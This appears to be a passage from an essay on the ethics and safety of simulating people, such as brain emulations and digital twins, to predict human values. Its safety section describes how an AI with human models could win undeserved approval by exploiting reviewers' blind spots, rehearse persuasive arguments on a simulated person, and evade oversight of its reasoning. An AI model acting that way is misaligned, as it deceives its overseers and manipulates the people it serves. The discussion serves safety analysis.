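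Learned imitators are the hardest to judge on a functionalist view. An imitator of Fred may report pain only because people like Fred write such things, so its reports are poor evidence that it feels pain. But an imitator accurate enough to predict Fred in entirely new situations might have had to learn something close to how he thinks. Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

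Anders Sandberg, who helped draw up the 2008 plan for brain emulation, addresses this uncertainty in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which recommends judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. The bioethics site BioEdge reports that he would assume any emulation may have the same mental properties as its original. In an example quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too.

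Sandberg's rule is sensible for emulations, since it works without a theory of consciousness. It is less helpful for an imitator, which copies a person's answers but not the brain that produced them. The rule also doesn't make it easy to spare real animals. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's point that virtual laboratory animals will be useful only once they are accurate, and making them accurate will probably require experiments on real ones.

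### The case of Emma

Even if a finished emulation had a good life, its builders might have to create many damaged minds first. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with Emma, a fictional emulation that a company called OpenMind develops in 2080.

OpenMind builds Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers and starts by averaging many of their brains' settings. This produces a jumble with no clear beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma is in a state like dreaming or psychosis and probably has fragmented experiences and emotions. She needs about another million years of trial and error to become coherent. The company then tests whether she is safe. It makes her believe she has escaped, puts her through betrayal and bereavement, and erases her memory or alters her mind whenever she makes the wrong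 choice. Later, copies of her spend about ten billion subjective years in group tests.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys versions of her and makes her suffer. It also deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer in ways we can't imagine.

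OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not otherwise have existed. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. If you steal $1,000 from a colleague, having once helped her get a bigger pay rise is no excuse. The finished Emma's pleasure also doesn't benefit the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted.

The company might also claim that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations even worse. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would create the race they feared. Bradley and Saad don't rule out ethical development, but they see a strong presumption against creating such minds until someone has solved these problems.

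Emma resembles the generic human that Schons expects the first emulations to represent, so the confused early stages are relevant to value prediction. The millions of years are fictional, though, and builders with better scans might need far less trial and error. Some of the ten wrongs would also undermine the prediction. OpenMind changes Emma's values to make her useful, but a brainwashed simulation of Fred would no longer predict what Fred values. Deception is harder to avoid, because a simulated Fred who knows he is in a test may answer differently.

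Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests that matter for its own sake, so they don't need to be certain that Emma is conscious. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has such interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, ten billion subjective years of testing would amount on average to 100 million years of human experience. That seems too much to ignore, though a few short runs would give a much smaller figure.

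### Consent

Nobody can consent to their own creation, but an emulation of a volunteer at least remembers volunteering. The builders could describe the whole procedure to Fred before scanning him, then ask the emulated Fred as soon as he wakes whether he still agrees. Emulating Fred therefore has a large advantage over simulating Emma, who never chose any of it.

Fred's consent probably isn't enough, because it covers only what happens to Fred, and the emulation has to live with the result. Bradley and Saad add that consent to serious harm for other people's benefit needs especially strong evidence, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. An emulation's mind may also change a great deal, so the builders would have to keep asking the emulation for consent, reminding him each time that he was a simulation.

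Builders might want to design a mind that is happy to serve. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that dives joyfully into the sun because its makers gave it that desire. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating such a mind would be acceptable, and they point out that OpenMind can't simply install Emma's values at the start. Her makers would also need her consent to the process that produces her consent. Bostrom and Shulman think that designing an AI's motivations isn't generally wrong, but that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect the AI. The approach also wouldn't work for value prediction, because a Fred redesigned to enjoy experiments wouldn't have the values that the simulation was meant to predict.

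Even a willing emulation would depend completely on whoever controlled its computer. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access could erase it, alter it or secretly copy it. Chomanski tests whether creating someone so vulnerable is acceptable by imagining a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child. The condition is that a man gets a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child instantly. Accepting seems fine if everyone in the man's world is perfectly just, and clearly wrong if everyone is a sadist. Chomanski concludes that the answer depends mostly on institutions, and he would trust several competing ones more than a single authority. If an AI runs the simulations as part of its own thinking, those institutions would have to inspect that thinking. Bostrom and Shulman accept that this may be necessary.

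### Copying, pausing and deleting

Testing a simulated person means making copies, and it isn't obvious how to count them. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) compares emulating one woman, Alice, living a good life N times with emulating N different people living good lives once each. The emulations never interact or affect the outside world, and Alice's runs are identical. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V, and copying Alice takes fewer resources because it requires only one scan.

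Kent finds this hard to accept. One alternative, which he calls replication futility, is that repeating Alice's life adds no value. A weaker one, replication inferiority, is that N repetitions are worth less than N different lives. He also argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade of red, can't matter much, so if exact repetitions add little value, near-repetitions must too. Otherwise an AI told to maximise the number of good lives could run trivial variations of whichever good life needs the least computation everywhere. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one.

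Kent discusses good lives, but builders would mostly need to know about bad ones. Suppose they run the same miserable day 100 times. On Bostrom and Shulman's view, this causes 100 days of misery. If replication futility applies to suffering, running the day 100 times is no worse than running it once. That seems much harder to believe than the same claim about happiness, and it would be reckless to rely on it. It would also apply to few of the builders' tests, because they have to give Fred arguments in different orders to see how far his views diverge, and the runs soon become different lives.

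Pausing an emulation is probably the least harmful of these acts. Fred would feel nothing while paused, and when he restarted he would notice only that time had passed. But if nobody ever restarts him, it is hard to see how pausing differs from death.

Deletion is worse when no other copy exists. If the builders saved Fred an hour ago, deleting him destroys an hour of experience, which some people would compare to forgetting an evening. But if they last saved him before a 50-year deliberation, deleting him destroys someone with 50 years of memories and possibly very different values. A real version of Leake's procedure would be troubling for a similar reason, because each week of thought would require a new Fred with one week to live.

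### What the safeguards cost

Simpler models are the most obvious way to avoid harm. A cognitive model with a few fitted numbers almost certainly has no moral status, and it may be enough to predict a choice between two kidney patients. An AI could also predict the range of opinion in a whole population without modelling each person closely. But coarse models lose what distinguishes Fred from similar people, and they are least reliable at predicting how he would change after years of reflection. Nobody knows how coarse a model has to be to be safe, so the builders might give up a lot of accuracy and still create someone with moral status.

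Reasoning about a mind without running it could preserve more detail. But it is least reliable for the surprising conclusions that might justify simulating Fred, and if it is detailed enough, it might amount to running him.

Blocking pain could spare simulated people suffering, but it would distort their answers. Bradley and Saad expect that disabling Emma's capacity for pain would impair her in other ways, and they note that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. If Fred couldn't feel pain, he might also stop caring whether others did. Arbital suggests choosing a happy person as the deliberator, which avoids altering anyone's mind but makes the sample less representative.

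Relying on volunteers could also skew the predictions, because people who would agree to brain emulation probably differ from everyone else in their attitudes to death, technology and risk. If the builders let emulations leave whenever they liked, those who stayed for a 200-year deliberation would be even more unusual. This bias matters less for predicting one volunteer's values than for predicting humanity's.

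Saving every simulated person instead of deleting them would barely reduce fidelity, because the builders could still run the same tests. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that stored minds could receive compensation later, once it was safe. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model that tracks every synapse would take 8,000 terabytes. Saving the final states of 100 runs would then take 800,000 terabytes, which is expensive but possible, whereas saving trillions of discarded hypotheses would not be possible. Bradley and Saad also ask when the builders should make each backup and who would guarantee that nobody eventually destroys it. A backup also can't undo past suffering, so the builders would still need to avoid making Fred miserable.

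## Safety risks of an AI that holds detailed models of people

A detailed model of Fred could harm the living Fred as well as the simulated one. An AI that can predict what he would approve of can probably also predict what would fool him. For this reason, *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people.

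### When approval stops being evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Its operators aren't sure the AI is safe, so they test it on data from invented cities, some of them very strange. The designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the operators should trust the designs depends partly on whether the AI models people.

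What people want on reflection can differ from how they judge whether they are getting it, such as by approving a plan after a quick look. A human model, as the term is used here, captures the judging. If an AI searches for designs that its model predicts people will approve of, it will find good designs, but also bad ones whose faults people overlook.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they might also approve 10% of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that are good is then

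0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

If the AI knows which faults the reviewers miss, they might approve 90% of the bad designs, and the share falls to

0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval now provides almost no evidence. The real Fred's approval could become similarly weak evidence if the builders keep adjusting his simulation until he likes its answers.

Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the problem, because operators who reject odd-looking designs and then modify the AI are still selecting for designs that look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, since operators apply it only occasionally, while an AI with a human model can apply it throughout its search. They compare this to the difference between a student who learns the subject and one who learns only from past exam papers.

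Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. If a programming error reversed the goal of an AI with an accurate model of human values, the AI would aim directly at what people hate. The same error in an AI that solves abstract puzzles may make it useless or dangerous, but wouldn't aim it at what people hate in particular. Even without such an error, others could threaten an AI that cares about people's values by threatening those people. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention harm to simulated people, and a small extra risk that part of a human model becomes an agent with its own goals.

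### Whether an AI could do without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant list several objections to their own proposal. An AI that knows nothing about people may not know what would harm them. The AI designing a transport system could minimise journey times without knowing that passengers don't want to be crushed, and its operators would have to anticipate every such complaint. The task itself also gives the AI information about people, since a transport system is designed for human passengers and even a puzzle contains clues about its designer. Finally, a system that proves theorems or manufactures things with atomic precision wouldn't obviously lead to a good future, because someone would still have to decide what to do with it.

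Bensinger's *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021) is an edited transcript of a conversation in which Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, raised a different objection. People can make an AI safer by overseeing how it thinks, but an AI that learns from their oversight will learn about them. Feedback on its reasoning probably conveys a lot about how the person giving it reasons, while feedback on results can be fairly independent of that person. Avoiding human models could therefore mean giving up oversight of the AI's reasoning, which is one of the better safeguards.

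Garrabrant was much less hopeful about oversight. He thought that after twenty years of work, inspectors might be able to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope that they could tell whether an AI was modeling people legitimately or in order to manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder to draw, but thought the AI's task matters more than its training method. Shah would steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

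One reader asked about a compromise in which an AI has unlimited ability at physical tasks but understands people no better than a five-year-old does. Such an AI might be bad at manipulating people, but it would also be bad at judging what they want.

Value prediction requires a model of people, so the builders must decide which other systems should have access to it. They could keep the simulated Fred separate from the AI that makes plans and consult him only about finished plans. This would help if they consulted him rarely, but if the planner received his verdict on thousands of drafts, it would gradually learn his weaknesses, and the separation would achieve very little.

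Kumar and Garrabrant also suggested favouring AI that learns in artificial environments over AI that learns from human text and video. Developers have mostly done the opposite, and today's leading systems are language models, which already contain a great deal of information about people in general. A simulated person would add detailed information about one individual, and persuasion experiments give some idea of how dangerous that is.

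### How much personal information helps persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three studies, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

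The researchers personalised the models in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons in the prompt. They trained others on conversations labelled with this information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. They also used a separate model to predict, from all of this information, which of several replies would be most persuasive. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

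| Change to the AI | Extra change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model of what persuades people, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same, for models their developers had already refined | 0.63 |
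| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The models changed opinions by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and personal information increased that effect by about a twentieth. None of the three methods added more than one point in any study. Telling the models to recast their arguments in moral terms, a strategy meant to appeal to the listener's own values, made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

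This is reassuring about profiles of individuals but not about human models in general. The model that picked replies had learned from 56,283 conversations how people's opinions change, so it is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. It raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Knowing what persuades people in general apparently gives an AI most of the benefit, even if it knows little about the person it is talking to.

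An AI can also win undeserved approval without a profile of the person. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A reviewer would struggle to check 25 claims about a transport system.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) calls the evidence on personalisation mixed. It cites short online debates in which an AI with participants' demographic details changed opinions more often than human debaters did. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the AI's skill from the effect of the information it had. The paper also cites tailored conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. These may have worked because the AI could answer each person's particular reasons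 with facts, a kind of personalisation that needs no profile beyond the conversation.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that personalisation failed in some earlier studies, so a small effect may sometimes mean that the AI made little use of what it knew. To avoid this, its own experiment has the personalised assistants refer openly to the participant's background. Participants decide whether to accept an expert's recommended budget, talk to one of four assistants, and decide again. The assistants vary separately in warmth and in whether they use the person's background, so that the effect of warmth isn't mistaken for the effect of personal knowledge. The paper also cites evidence that personalisation works on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones. If so, personalisation would be more useful for changing Fred's view of a budget than his view of Steve.

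None of these experiments gave an AI anything close to a faithful simulation of a person. An AI that had one could try a thousand arguments on the simulated Fred and use only the best on the real Fred. Current digital twins are too inaccurate for this to work well, but any improvement that made them better at predicting values would probably also make them better for rehearsing arguments. A nine-minute conversation about politics is also unlike years of personal advice from an assistant that remembers everything, which is the more worrying situation. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes closer to it by studying personalised advice over time, comparing assistants that rely on memory of past conversations with ones that rely on a survey.

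### Brain-inspired AI without the person

Emulation research could also help create dangerous AI before it produces a single simulated person. Bostrom raised this concern in *Superintelligence* and summarised it in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014). Researchers might learn enough about how the brain works to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows elements from biology without copying anyone's brain. He thought work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it achieved even a crude, distorted emulation. He considered this a bad route because it can succeed without the builders fully understanding what they have built.

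Eth draws the argument as a J-shaped curve that plots safety against similarity to the brain. The curve starts at moderate safety for AI designed from scratch. It falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and it is harder to give them chosen values, and it is lowest at neuromorphic AI. It rises again only near a full copy of a person's brain, which brings that person's compassion with it.

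Commercial pressure could lead developers to stop before a copy of a person is faithful enough to reproduce that person's values. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, reproducing values might require a more faithful copy than producing a useful worker does. A company that wanted only the worker would have no reason to continue.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* applies this concern to current research plans. Its author thinks a true emulation would be extremely valuable, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful because AI developers would use the partial results. The paper especially criticizes using machine learning to fill gaps in our knowledge of the biology. It is much easier to find some procedure that learns well than to find the one a particular person's neurons use, so the result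 might behave like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else. Mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns may be safer, and the author partly accepts an argument that such mapping is beneficial.

The concern was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Language models have become very capable with little help from emulation research, and the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought very little was known about how to build neuromorphic systems. Since emulation is probably decades away, its by-products may arrive too late to affect AI much. They could still matter if the brain learns from far fewer examples than today's AI systems do and someone discovers how it does so.

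Mineault and colleagues present the case for brain-based designs. People have long experience of human minds, so they could apply their existing intuitions and moral rules to a detailed brain model and work with it naturally. If the model failed, it might fail in human-like ways. Training on brain data might also rule out many of the stranger forms of intelligence, though Mineault and colleagues say this premise needs careful examination.

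Familiarity with Fred would help people notice if an emulation of him became paranoid. It could also mislead them, because they would expect something that talks like Fred to keep wanting what Fred wants. If the system talked like a human but learned in an alien way, the intuitions that are supposed to help keep it safe would be unreliable.

### Who may model whom

A simulated person is also a privacy risk. A thief could learn more from a good simulation of Fred than from his diary, because the thief could ask it about things Fred never wrote down or told anyone. Its answers might reveal secrets Fred would pay to keep. The simulation would also contain information about other people, such as Steve, who appears in Fred's emails and memories but never agreed to be included.

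European law already covers much of this kind of modelling. The General Data Protection Regulation (2016) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. Modelling a living person's values would almost certainly count as profiling. The regulation forbids using data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It also limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone.

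However, the law exempts purely personal or household activities, so a relative who built a simulated Fred for private use might not have to follow it. It also doesn't protect the dead, although member countries may make their own rules. This leaves a gap for brain emulation, which currently requires the person to be dead. The law's categories also fit poorly with a model that nobody set out to build. For example, an assistant that stores years of conversations may come to predict its user's values quite well as a by-product of being helpful.

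Developers could reduce the risk by collecting less personal information. Park's simulations lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted most of each interview, so a two-hour interview about someone's life may be far more than is needed for most predictions. The extra detail probably matters most for people with unusual views, who would have to choose between revealing more about themselves and getting worse predictions.

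People who are not modeled may have no influence on an AI that consults models of others. The main studies of simulated individuals recruited Americans, and digital twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated people. Emulation could be far more selective, and Eth warns that unethical people might have the means to get themselves emulated.

A commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group proposed avoiding human vices by using elephants as the model, since they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Even if elephants were perfectly gentle, modeling one would not help predict what a particular person wants, and modeling a carefully chosen, very virtuous person might not be much better.
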